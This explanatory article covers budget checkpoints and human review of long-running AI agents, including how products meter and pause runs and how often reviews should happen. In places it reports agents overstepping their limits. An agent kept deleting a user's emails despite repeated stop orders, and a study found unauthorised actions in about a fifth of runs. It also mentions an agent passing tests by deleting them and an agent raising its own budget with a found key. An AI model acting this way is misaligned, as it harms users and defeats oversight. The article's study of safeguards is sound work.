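# Budget checkpoints for human approval in long-running AI agents, and approval fatigue

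## What a budget checkpoint is and what it is for

A budget checkpoint is a pause that begins when an AI agent has used up an allowance of steps, time, tokens or money, and ends only when someone renews the allowance. Companies that run agents use these pauses to control costs. Some writers on AI governance also recommend them as a safety measure, because a pause lets a person review what the agent has done before it continues. The safety benefit depends on the person paying attention, and people lose attention when they answer many approval requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

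A developer might go home in the evening and leave an agent with a $5 budget to repair a failing test suite, the collection of programs that check whether a larger program works. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. In each pass, called a step, the model chooses an action and sees the result. To run the tests, the model outputs a request, and the software executes the command and returns the output. This action is a tool call, as is opening a file, changing a line of code or searching the web. By midnight the agent has fixed most of the failures, but one test is "flaky", meaning it passes on some runs and fails on others, and the agent keeps trying to fix it. At 2 a.m. the bill reaches $5. The software stops sending requests to the model, and the half-finished changes stay as they are until the developer comes in, reviews the work and decides whether to allow another $5.

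The run is invented, but the problem is common. Avilla (2026) warns in *Budgets*, a tutorial for developers building on Anthropic's AI models, that a coding agent can retry a flaky test all night, and that without a budget limit its owner finds out from the invoice.

The $5 is the agent's budget for one run. Steps cost money because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. *Task budgets*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a three-step example in which a user asks for a security audit of some code and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first step, the model uses 5,000 tokens to reason and request a check of the software packages that the code relies on. In the second, it reads 2,800 tokens of results and uses 4,000 to reason and request a search of the code. In the third, it reads 1,200 tokens of search results and writes a 6,000-token report.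 The agent finishes after using 19,000 tokens, so the budget makes no difference to this run. It matters only in runs that don't finish so far below the limit.

### What happens when the budget runs out

Products differ in what they do at the limit, and the word "budget" covers all of it.

Some budgets, called terminal caps, end the run when they are used up. *Budget*, part of the documentation for aide, a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a user who sets a limit of 100,000 tokens for a task, including all retries. When the tokens are gone, the task stops. A terminal cap fully protects the user against a surprise bill, but the drawback is that the agent may stop partway through a task. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that someone shuts down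 after it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

With an advisory budget, the software shows the model how much it has left so that the model can pace itself, but does not stop it at the limit. In the token budgets of the audit example, the model sees a running countdown, hidden from the user, so that it can summarise its findings before the budget runs out. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap" because the model may exceed the budget when stopping partway through an action would do more damage than finishing it. If the budget is far too small for a long coding task, the model may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. In the overnight run, an advisory budget might have led the model to report the flaky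 test as unsolved and finish, or the model might have exceeded the budget. Neither outcome would have required human approval.

A budget checkpoint is enforced like a terminal cap, but the run can resume afterward. With the feature in Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a developer sets a dollar limit at the start of a run, and the platform makes no new requests to the model once the run has cost that much. The agent's files and work history remain, and raising the limit resumes the work where it stopped. Avilla demonstrates this on an agent compiling a market report, with a deliberately tiny limit of 10 cents. The agent paused at 12 cents, because the request that crosses the limit still finishes. It had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. Avilla then raised the limit to $5, and the agent completed the report for a total of $1.83.

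### The difference from a permission prompt

Most people who have used an agent know the permission prompt, which appears when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, such as deleting files or sending money, and asks a person to allow that one action. A budget checkpoint instead appears after the agent has done a certain amount of work, whatever that work was.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat approval gates and budget caps as parts of separate designs. Their "approval gate" blocks an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Budget caps belong to a design made of nested containment layers, which also restrict access to files and the network. One reason they give for these layers is that actions that are safe individually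 can be dangerous in combination.

Budget checkpoints and permission prompts each catch problems that the other misses. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. That purchase is a single tool call. A budget of the kind that Anthropic offers counts model tokens, web searches and running time, so it would not include the fare, and the agent would have bought the ticket long before reaching its limit. A permission prompt for purchases would have stopped it. In the flaky test example, every edit is harmless, and a person approving them one by one would find the fortieth as reasonable as the first. The problem is the number of edits, which only a mechanism that counts can detect.

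Budget checkpoints also differ from permission prompts in timing. A person who answers a prompt can prevent the action, while a person at a checkpoint sees what the agent has already done. In discussing logs of agent activity, Shavit and colleagues argue that actions people can review only afterward should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The same reasoning applies to everything an agent does between two checkpoints. Code edits are well suited to this arrangement because programmers keep old versions, but emails to customers are poorly suited to it.

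A product can use both permission prompts and budget checkpoints, and Anthropic's platform does. It reports waiting for permission and running out of budget as separate conditions. A user can answer an outstanding permission prompt while the budget is exhausted, but the answer does not restart the agent.

### The safety argument

Budget checkpoints have an obvious use in controlling cost. The safety case for them takes more explaining, and it starts from the difficulty of vouching for a long run in advance. Shavit and colleagues point out that agents often have to get a long sequence of actions right, so rare failures compound. Suppose each step independently carries a 1% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, in a run of 10 steps, and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in a run of 100. These figures are only illustrative, since real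 agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a longer run does leave more room for mistakes and for later work to build on them.

With a budget checkpoint, the user authorises a fixed amount of work instead of the whole task, and the agent's authority expires when that amount is used up. Software outside the model counts the work and withholds the next request at the limit, so the stop does not depend on the model noticing a problem. This matters most when the model is competently doing the wrong thing. For example, an agent running overnight might have found that it can make the test suite pass by deleting the tests that fail.

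A budget checkpoint stops the agent when its budget runs out and keeps it stopped until a person lets it continue. An off switch works only if someone notices trouble and presses it, so it doesn't help at 2 a.m. when nobody is watching. At a checkpoint, the person can inspect the changes, correct the instructions or close the run before the agent does any more work. If the person does inspect the changes, the agent can continue with a mistake or an unwanted goal for at most one budget's worth of work before someone sees it.

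A budget limits how much work an agent does, so it limits harm only to the extent that harm grows with work. An agent can delete a database for less than a cent. The budget must also cover everything that acts on the agent's behalf. Many agents can start sub-agents, which are further copies that take on parts of the task. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, has all of a run's sub-agents share one budget, because if each had its own, a run could multiply its limit by starting more of them.

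### Where the argument comes from

The idea that limits on time and resources make AI safer is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task such as translating a text, and argued against picturing it as a single agent with open-ended goals. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described such services as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

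In Drexler's account, the limits work mainly by changing what a system has reason to do. Drexler argues that preserving itself and gathering resources help a system only with goals of indefinite scope and duration. This is a reply to a common worry in AI safety, that a capable system will try to do both because they help with almost any goal. For a system with a small task and a short time to do it in, they would be a waste of effort, and developers who penalise waste in training will tend to remove them. A system can still ask for advice when it expects people to be concerned and is unsure of their approval, and people can monitor development from outside and intervene. But in Drexler's treatment of bounded tasks and of human guidance, no system halts at a limit and waits for a person to renew it.

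Renewal is slightly at odds with Drexler's argument. If the developer adds $5 every morning for a month, the agent keeps the same goal and files throughout, and the task is bounded only in that someone could have ended it. The protection then has to come from the person who renews the budget.

In their OpenAI paper, Shavit and colleagues write that those who deploy agents can make them periodically "time out" until a human "reviews and reauthorizes them". This is nearly the definition of a budget checkpoint, with time as the budget. Its stated purpose is to reduce accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. They do not present the time-out as a defence against an agent with goals of its own. They warn that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as systems grow more capable, since an agent could, for example, persuade someone by email to take an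 action that it is not allowed to take itself. They treat approval of particular high-stakes actions, such as a large and irreversible payment, as a separate measure. They give the time-out a single sentence, without saying how long the interval should be or offering evidence that it works.

### Two assumptions

The safety argument holds only if the pause stays switched on. Shavit and colleagues note that operators must weigh limits of this kind against the loss of usefulness. An agent that sits idle from 2 a.m. until the start of the working day is an obvious example of that loss. On Anthropic's platform, the budget is optional. When a run reaches its limit, the developer can restart it by raising the limit or removing it. Removing the limit also prevents any later budget pause in that run, because the run can never have a budget again.

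The argument also assumes that whoever renews the budget examines the work. Anthropic's platform requires only the second step of "reviews and reauthorizes." The agent resumes as soon as the platform accepts a new limit, even if no one has looked at the work. Avilla suggests that operators with many agents notify a supervising program, rather than a person, when a budget runs out, and the program can decide whether to raise the limit. A person who does want to review the work may find little to examine. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent had left a list of searches and no text.

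Rubber-stamping, or approving without examining, was a known danger from the start. Shavit and colleagues observe that people who must approve many decisions have to approve each one quickly, and they ask whether minimum review times might help. Huang and Zhou describe users who click "approve" by reflex when there are too many prompts. These remarks concern permission prompts and come without measurements, and they may not apply unchanged to budget checkpoints. Budget checkpoints are less frequent, which should spare the reviewer's attention, but at each one the reviewer must make a single decision about hours of work rather than about one command.

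## How a budget is counted and how the pause works

To stop an agent for a human decision, software has to count the agent's work, detect when the count reaches the limit, and pause the agent without losing what it has done. Products do this differently, which affects how much an agent can do between pauses and whether a person takes part at all. Most public information about these mechanisms comes from the companies' own documentation, which covers budget limits rather than permission prompts. The documentation describes how the software should behave, and there are only a few recorded runs to check it against.

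### What the software counts

Steps are the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent asked to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first step, it runs the tests and finds three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. It then reports that it is done. A limit of two steps would have stopped it just before the edit.

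Those three steps contained five tool calls. The step limit in TanStack, a set of web development tools, counts passes through the model, and a single pass can start many tool calls at once, according to the *maxIterations* documentation. A limit of 20 steps may therefore allow 20 actions or several hundred. Each step also counts the same regardless of size, so listing the files in a folder uses as much of the allowance as rewriting a thousand lines of code.

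Tokens are a better measure of how much the model reads and writes, but two products can count the same run very differently. A model keeps nothing in memory between requests, so the agent's software normally resends the whole conversation at every step. Anthropic's advisory token budget counts each piece of text once, which gave a total of 19,000 tokens for the three-step security audit. Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents, has a token limit that Docker defines as cumulative input plus output. During the audit, the software sent the model about 20,800 tokens and the model wrote 15,000, so the total under Docker's definition would be nearly 36,000.

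The gap between the length of the conversation and the total number of tokens sent grows as the run gets longer. Suppose that every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. After 100 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the software has resent the history at every step, for a total of 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 99,000 tokens, or 4.95 million. A budget of 1 million tokens would cover the whole run if it counted the length of the conversation, but would end the run before the 50th step if it counted every token sent. Software that shortens the history during the run would send less.

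A dollar limit measures different kinds of work in the same unit. For its session budgets, which cap the cost of a run, Anthropic adds up tokens at each model's list price, web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at 8 cents an hour. It uses list prices even for customers with negotiated discounts, so they reach the limit while their actual bill is still below it.

Dollar limits don't count usage that has no price. Docker Agent treats a model as free if it can't find a price for that model, as can happen with one that runs on the user's own computer. It displays a warning, but a dollar cap will never stop an agent that uses only that model. Anthropic avoids the problem by refusing to start a budgeted run if any model in the run lacks a list price.

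Prices also change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 was released on November 9, 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A developer who switches to the newer model gets 25% more tokens for the same $5. That is welcome if the budget is meant to control costs, but if it is meant to limit how much an agent does without review, the switch loosens that limit without anyone deciding to.

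Time seems the most natural unit for someone planning when to check on an agent. Docker Agent counts only the time that agents spend working, because a run sits idle while the user reads and types. Docker points out that with an ordinary clock, a two-minute budget could run out during a coffee break. But working time is a poor guide to how much an agent has done. In Avilla's market-report demonstration, the agent made 11 tool calls in about 14 seconds of work before it reached the 10-cent cap.

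None of these units measures damage. A 50-token command that deletes a database costs a fifth of a cent to write at Fable 5.2's prices, and it takes one step and perhaps a second or two. Setting several limits at once does not solve this. ZenSearch, a search service with AI agents, pauses a run when it exceeds any of the five budgets listed in *Cost & Auto-Resume*: cost, steps, tool calls, tokens and clock time. This catches more kinds of runaway work than a single limit would, but a short, harmful command fits easily within all five.

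### When the check runs

The cost of a request depends on how much the model writes, which isn't known until it has finished. Anthropic and Docker therefore check the total between requests and let the request that crosses the limit finish. So does LiteLLM, a program that relays agents' requests to AI companies and keeps a running total of the cost. As a result, runs overshoot their budgets. Anthropic gives the example of a run with a 50-cent cap that pauses at 53 cents. A sample message in Docker's documentation shows $0.0312 spent out of $0.03, and one in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* shows $5.0032 out of $5.

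The excess in these examples is tiny, but it can be much larger. A single request to Fable 5.2 can contain up to 1 million tokens, and the model can write up to 128,000 in reply. At standard prices, that costs about $8 for the input and $5 for the output, so a run with a $5 budget could in principle stop at $18.

The overshoot could be higher still if several agents share the work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead agent that investigates a problem while other agents search through error logs, support tickets and software release history. Each agent's line of work, which Anthropic calls a thread, draws on one shared budget and has no cap of its own. When the money runs out, each thread may have a request under way, and all of those requests finish. With ten threads, the theoretical overshoot is about $130. Large groups of agents may become more common on the platform,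 because since October 2026 an agent there has been able to write a program that runs many other agents, for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents.

Orbyt Labs, a small software company, found overshoot in its own tests in September 2026. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports that runs with a one-cent ceiling stopped at about 48 and 40 cents. Those figures are estimates of subscription usage, not invoiced amounts, and the overshoot looks dramatic because almost any request would exceed one cent. The more useful finding is that the company had misdescribed its limit. In its test plan, it called the ceiling a reservation, but the records showed that runs stopped only after exceeding it.

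With a reservation, the software would instead set aside the most that a request could cost before sending it, and would refuse to send it if the remaining budget could not cover that amount. The run could then never exceed its budget, but it would often stop with money left. With a worst case of $13 per request, a $5 budget would not allow even one, unless the developer also limited the length of requests and replies. ZenSearch makes one check of this kind at the start, rejecting the run if its estimated worst-case total cost is above the cap.

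Exceeding a budget by one request rarely matters for cost control, but whether it matters for safety depends on what that request starts. On Anthropic's platform, a tool call already in progress can still return its result after the budget has run out, and a user can still approve one that is waiting for permission. Docker notes that its time limit will not interrupt a tool that has already started, so if an agent with a ten-minute budget starts an hour-long command, the command runs for the full hour.

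### What happens during the pause

When a run on Anthropic's platform reaches its budget, each thread pauses before its next request. The platform reports the tokens and money spent, then marks the run as idle with the reason `budget_reached`, which lets other software distinguish the pause from a finished task. The platform keeps the conversation, the files and the state of the agent's tools.

If the request that crosses the limit also completes the task, the thread's status shows that it is done, but the run's status is `budget_reached`. Someone who checks only the run's status may then add money to a task that is already complete.

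During the pause, the platform accepts only messages that settle work in progress, such as the result of a tool call or the answer to a permission prompt. It records them without sending anything to the model, and it rejects new instructions. A reviewer cannot ask the agent why it rewrote a file, because answering would require a new request to the model, so the reviewer has to work from the files and the log.

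The person must raise the limit before asking the question or correcting the instructions, and raising it immediately restarts the old work. Sending an interrupt first does not prevent this, because the platform accepts interrupts during the pause but ignores them. A cautious reviewer could raise the limit by only a few cents and then send the correction, so that the agent could do little of the old work before the correction arrives.

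Someone also has to find out that the agent has paused. A program connected to the run receives the notice as it happens. For companies with too many agents to follow this way, Avilla recommends a webhook, an automatic message that the platform sends to a web address the developer chooses. The platform sends one message when a run reaches its limit, identifying the run.

The program that receives the webhook can renew the budget itself, so a developer could write a few lines of code that add $5 whenever a notice arrives. The run would still pause at every limit, but no person would review it.

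### How the work resumes

Avilla's demonstration, which Anthropic published in July 2026, covers the whole sequence. The agent was asked to write a report on companies that sell software for monitoring computer systems, and its instructions didn't limit how many sources it could read. Under the 10-cent cap, it made 11 tool calls, which were a short script with a list of search queries and then ten web searches. The searches probably account for most of the 12 cents the run had cost when it paused, since ten searches cost 10 cents at Anthropic's listed price.

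Avilla first tried to change the cap to 1 cent. The platform refused, because a new cap has to be higher than the amount already spent. It accepted a cap of $5, and the agent carried on without further instruction. The agent made roughly a hundred more tool calls, most of them searches and page fetches, and saved the report shortly before it finished at $1.83. Because it wrote the report so late, a reviewer at a second pause, at $1.50 for example, might still have had nothing to read.

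The run is good evidence that the pause and restart work as Anthropic describes. Avilla raised the cap simply because that was the next step of the tutorial, so the run provides no evidence about human review.

A developer can raise the cap on a run as often as necessary but cannot restore it after removing it. If a budgeted run starts to use a model that has no list price, the platform can no longer calculate what the run costs. It may then pause the run and reject any new cap, in which case the developer can resume the work only by removing the cap.

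The cap applies to each run separately. If a developer schedules an agent to run every night with a $20 budget, each run gets its own $20, and a month of runs can cost about $600. Limiting the total requires a separate control on the company's spending.

### Other products at the limit

ZenSearch limits both the number of renewals and the size of each one. When a run exceeds a budget, the agent writes a partial answer that includes the reason for stopping, and the software saves the state of the run. This gives the user something to judge, which Avilla's agent did not. The user can then press a Continue button, which adds a fresh allowance of money, steps, tokens and time, even if only one had run out. After a set number of renewals, ZenSearch abandons the run.

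ZenSearch resumes a paused scheduled run without human approval at the next scheduled opportunity, typically up to three times. If each allowance is $1, the run can cost about $4 in total, counting the original allowance and three renewals. The pauses add no oversight in these runs, and only the cap on renewals limits how much the agent can spend.

Docker Agent has two kinds of limit, and only one lets the user continue the run. When an agent reaches its step limit, the program asks the user whether to continue. This limit is a budget checkpoint, though it is off unless someone sets it. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, many agents have it set at 20 to 50 steps. When an agent reaches its limit on money, tokens or working time, the program stops the run and offers no way to continue. The user has to edit the configuration file to raise that limit.

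Docker's reason is that a budget is "a ceiling you set deliberately", so changing it should take more than answering a question on the screen. To warn the user, a display turns amber well before the limit and red just short of it, and the message at the end names the setting that stopped the run. The program counts money, tokens and time across all the messages in a session, so the user cannot accidentally renew the budget by typing another message.

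LiteLLM lets a developer cap each session, for example at 25 requests or $5. Once a session reaches its cap, LiteLLM rejects each new request with error code 429, the standard code for "too many requests". The agent's own software has to handle the error. It could save the work and notify someone, or it could crash.

The agent could also keep trying until its counter expires, which in LiteLLM happens after one hour by default. If it then tried again under the same session label, it would start with a fresh allowance without anyone's approval. A developer who wants a limit to last all night has to lengthen the expiry period.

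In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a limit on steps or dollars ends the loop with an error, but the error includes an identifier that the developer's program can use to resume the conversation under a higher limit. The developer's code determines whether the limit works as a terminal cap or a budget checkpoint, so a product can have a "budget" setting without ever asking a person to decide whether to continue.

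### Budgets that the model has to keep

Anthropic's "task budgets" are advisory token budgets. The model paces itself using a countdown that the developer cannot see, so a developer who wants to know how much of the budget remains has to count the tokens separately.

The smallest task budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, which it also gives as an example of a budget clearly too small for several hours of coding. If the model refuses a task because the budget is too small, the refusal can look like a fault in the model or the request. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals after setting a budget to raise it before changing anything else.

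The countdown can also be wrong. Some software resends the full conversation and also lowers the budget it reports by the number of tokens already used. The countdown then falls too fast, and the model finishes too soon. Compaction can cause the opposite error. In compaction, software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits within the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's server keeps no record of how many tokens the model used before the summary, so the countdown starts again from the full budget unless the developer's software passes on the remaining amount.

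An advisory budget cannot guarantee that the agent stops, so Anthropic recommends combining it with an enforced limit on the length of each reply. That limit does not cap the number of replies, so the two together still do not put a hard limit on the run.

### Limits outside the model and instructions inside it

A user could try to create a checkpoint without special software by telling the agent to stop after 20 steps and ask before continuing. The instruction would be part of the text the model reads, so it would work only while it stayed in that text and the model followed it.

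Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, relied on an instruction of this kind in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, an article for Fortune magazine, that Yue first tried the agent on a small test inbox and then used it on the real one. According to Yue's own account, reproduced by Willison (2026), the instruction was to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told to. It worked well on the test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost along with the older text.

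The agent began to delete emails. In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and ordered the agent to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, including one to discard everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

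Yue's own explanation is that compaction removed the instruction. This is plausible but may be incomplete. Anthropic warns that summaries in its own agent software may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation. However, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This does not refute the explanation, because a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. Compaction also does not explain why the agent carried on after several fresh orders to stop.

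Yue's instruction was about approving actions, so the closest equivalent in software is a permission prompt. Developers who use Anthropic's toolkit can write a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call and can block it. The hook runs in the developer's program, outside the text that the model reads, so compaction cannot remove it. A hook that required Yue's approval for every deletion would have stopped the first one, whether or not the instruction was still in the model's context.

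A budget checkpoint has the same protection against forgetting, since the counter also runs outside the model. But it might still have come too late for Yue. The messages in the screenshot cover three minutes, and a single command can discard a large part of an inbox. A $5 budget would very likely have allowed all of it. A budget of two or three steps might have limited the loss, but it would also have interrupted the agent constantly while it was only reading.

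Developers can partly remedy this while keeping the rule in the model's text. Anthropic advises them to put lasting rules in a file that its software adds to every request, so that compaction does not remove them. The model is then much more likely to receive the rule, but it may still not obey. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon gave agents built on four leading models 286 everyday tasks with limits on what the agents could do. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one action the user had not authorised. The researchers built the tasks around situations that encourage agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different. The limits also concerned particular actions and not the amount of work.

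Enforcing a budget outside the model works only if the agent can't reach the controls. Many coding agents can read files and run commands on their owner's computer. If that computer also stores the access key the owner uses to change budgets on Anthropic's platform, an agent that found the key could raise its own limit, and the platform would accept the change as if the owner had made it.

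## How often an agent should stop for review

The right size for a budget depends on how often the work needs a review. Frequent reviews take up people's time, but rare ones let mistakes go unnoticed for longer. Engineers studied this trade-off long before AI agents existed, in computers that crash and factory machines that drift out of adjustment. Their formulas apply to agents with a few changes. The evidence comes from those fields, from automatic checks on AI models, and from people approving single actions or reviewing code, not from people at budget checkpoints.

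### Saving work on computers that crash

Operators of long computing jobs periodically save the program's state, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. Computer scientists call each save a checkpoint, though it involves no review. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young worked out how often to save, which operators had previously decided by rules of thumb.

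Suppose a save takes s minutes and the computer fails once every M minutes on average. Saving every T minutes then takes up s/T of the running time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so failures waste another T/(2M) of the running time. The total is smallest when T = √(2sM).

Young applied the formula to an IBM computer that failed about every 14.72 hours and took 15 seconds to save, and found that it should save every 21 minutes. At the best interval, the time lost to saving always equals the time lost to repeating work. In this case, each was about 43 seconds per hour.

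Young's formula is an approximation that works when failures are rare. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a more exact version and compares it with simulations. If each save takes five minutes and there is one failure a day, Young's formula gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's gives 117. With a failure every 15 minutes, the intervals are 12 and 9 minutes, and Young's formula is no longer reliable.

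### Faults that nobody notices

Unlike a crash, a misunderstood task gives no obvious sign of failure, and the agent keeps working. Factory inspection is a closer comparison. A machine slips out of adjustment and makes bad parts until an inspector finds the fault by testing a sample. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval for a process* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) assumes that faults begin at a constant average rate, that only an inspection can reveal them, and that the machine never corrects itself.

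The same assumptions give a simple model of an agent under review. Someone reviews its work every T hours, and each review takes c minutes. Harmful faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each does d minutes' worth of damage per hour until someone finds it. Each review catches an existing fault with probability p, the catch rate.

A fault begins, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 hours later. A reviewer with catch rate p needs 1/p reviews on average to find the fault, and each review after the first adds another T hours. The mean time to discovery is therefore

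T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, use the same expression for factory inspections. Multiplying it by the fault rate and the hourly damage, and adding the cost of reviewing, gives the total loss per hour:

c/T + λdT(1/p − 1/2).

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when

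T = √(c / [λd(1/p − 1/2)]).

For a perfect reviewer, p is 1 and the formula becomes √(2c/(λd)), which has the same form as Young's.

Murthy and Rambabu applied a fuller model, which also includes the cost of false alarms, to two iron foundries. The best plans sampled cast plates every 80 minutes and cylinder liners every 23 minutes. Compared with a plain hourly schedule, the model's estimated costs were 14% lower for the plates and 34% lower for the liners. The plans also changed the sample sizes and the alarm threshold, so the interval accounts for only part of the saving.

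### A worked example

Suppose a review takes 5 minutes, an agent introduces a harmful fault once every 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and every hour a fault goes unnoticed adds an hour of repair work (d = 60 minutes). A perfect reviewer should check the agent every 2.9 hours. Reviews and repairs then take a total of 3.5 minutes per hour the agent runs.

A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of faults should check every 47 minutes, for a total loss of 12.8 minutes per hour. According to the formula, poor reviewers should check more often because they need more chances to catch each fault.

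These inputs are illustrative. The catch rate comes from research, described in the next section, on permission prompts for single actions. At a budget checkpoint, the rate could be higher because the reviewer can take more time, or lower because there is much more to examine.

Rough estimates are good enough for the other inputs. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total loss by only 25%, from 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per hour for the perfect reviewer. Because the formula takes a square root, the estimated fault rate would have to be off by a factor of four to double or halve the interval.

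Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a similar rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work at regular intervals and, if it found an error, sent the model back to the last verified step. When the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 requests to the model, the intervals that needed the fewest requests in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. In a test on 100 new chains with a check every four steps, the model failed on one. It had failed on about half of a separate set without checks.

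The experiment shows that the square-root rule can work for the errors of a current model. But the checker was a program that never missed an error or got tired.

### When frequent reviews become careless

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, although people may check less carefully when they have to check more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves or rejects an agent's individual actions and tires with each request. In this model, safety is highest when the software refers only some actions to the person, and falls if it refers all of them.

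Code review is closer to a budget checkpoint, because the reviewer examines finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, over time, people reviewing agents' code approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer inline comments. Justified trust in agents that had done well could account for some of that decline, although the paper finds it larger than trust alone would explain. Fewer comments also don't prove that the reviewers missed more faults.

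Suppose the reviewer in the worked example catches 17% of faults when checking every 2.9 hours but only 5% when checking every 47 minutes. Both rates again come from research on single-action prompts, and matching them to these intervals is an assumption. The table compares the results with the earlier ones. Times are in minutes per hour of agent work, and each figure is rounded separately.

| Time between reviews | Catch rate | Average time to find a fault | Cost of reviewing | Cost of damage | Total |
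|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 hours | 100% | 1.4 hours | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 47 minutes | 13.6% | 5.3 hours | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 47 minutes | 5% | 15.2 hours | 6.4 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| 2.9 hours | 17% | 15.5 hours | 1.7 | 18.6 | 20.4 |

The tired reviewer does better with the longer interval, which is the opposite of the formula's result. Reviews at 47-minute intervals are 3.7 times as frequent, but each is 3.4 times less likely to catch a fault, so faults last about 15 hours at either interval. The extra reviews take almost five minutes per hour and prevent almost no damage. Many runs would also end before anyone found the fault.

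Whether frequent reviews are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how steeply attention declines. If halving the interval also halves the catch rate, faults take slightly longer to find than they did with the longer interval. But if the catch rate at 47-minute intervals stayed above about 6.5%, the frequent reviews would still cost less overall.

### Faults that don't fit the formula

The formula covers only damage that builds up over time. If an agent deletes a customer database, the whole loss happens at once, and no review interval makes it smaller. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a question asked after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". Estimates of d should exclude such losses, because including them would lead to more frequent reviews that prevent none of the loss.

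The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a fault. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a fault would then have a 23% chance of surviving ten reviews. But a reviewer who misses a subtle calculation error once will probably miss it again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that reviewing their output does not reliably detect.

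In the extreme case, the reviewer recognises 13.6% of faults at first sight and never recognises the rest. Reviewing more often then means finding only that 13.6% sooner, and the best interval in the worked example rises from 47 minutes to 7.8 hours. The average catch rate on a first look is the same in both cases, so someone choosing an interval also needs to know whether the reviewer finds faults on a second look that they missed on the first.

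If repeating a review doesn't catch more errors, a different kind of check will help more. In *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2017) studied computing errors that cause no crash. They place several quick, unreliable checks between slower checks that catch everything. One of the quick tools they cite catches about half of errors and adds almost no computing time. A developer could do the same by having software run tests every few minutes and asking a person for an occasional thorough review, although no human review catches everything. The paper's calculation also assumes that successive quick checks miss errors independently.

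Some faults are discovered without a review, for example when a test fails or a customer complains. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses systems in which symptoms like these appear some time after the failure. If an agent's mistakes usually show symptoms within an hour or two, reviews prevent less damage than the formula implies and can be further apart.

A review can also come too early to find much, as in Avilla's demonstration, where the agent paused before writing any of its report.

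### Costs and risks that change during a run

The worked example unrealistically assumes that a review takes 5 minutes whether it covers 47 minutes of work or 2.9 hours. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time a check takes is proportional to the amount of work it covers, the best policy is to check every step, because waiting saves no review time. Human reviews probably have a fixed part, such as remembering what the task was, and a part that grows with the amount of work. Only the time for the fixed part belongs in c when calculating the interval, since the reviewer has to spend the rest however often the agent stops.

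Waiting for the owner also adds a fixed amount of lost time to each review. Suppose an agent pauses at 2 a.m. and waits seven hours for its owner, and each idle hour is equivalent to losing 10 minutes of the owner's time. The review then takes the equivalent of 75 minutes of the owner's time instead of 5, and the best interval for a perfect reviewer grows from 2.9 to 11 hours. An agent that works overnight should therefore have a larger budget than one that works beside its owner, unless its faults would do much more damage.

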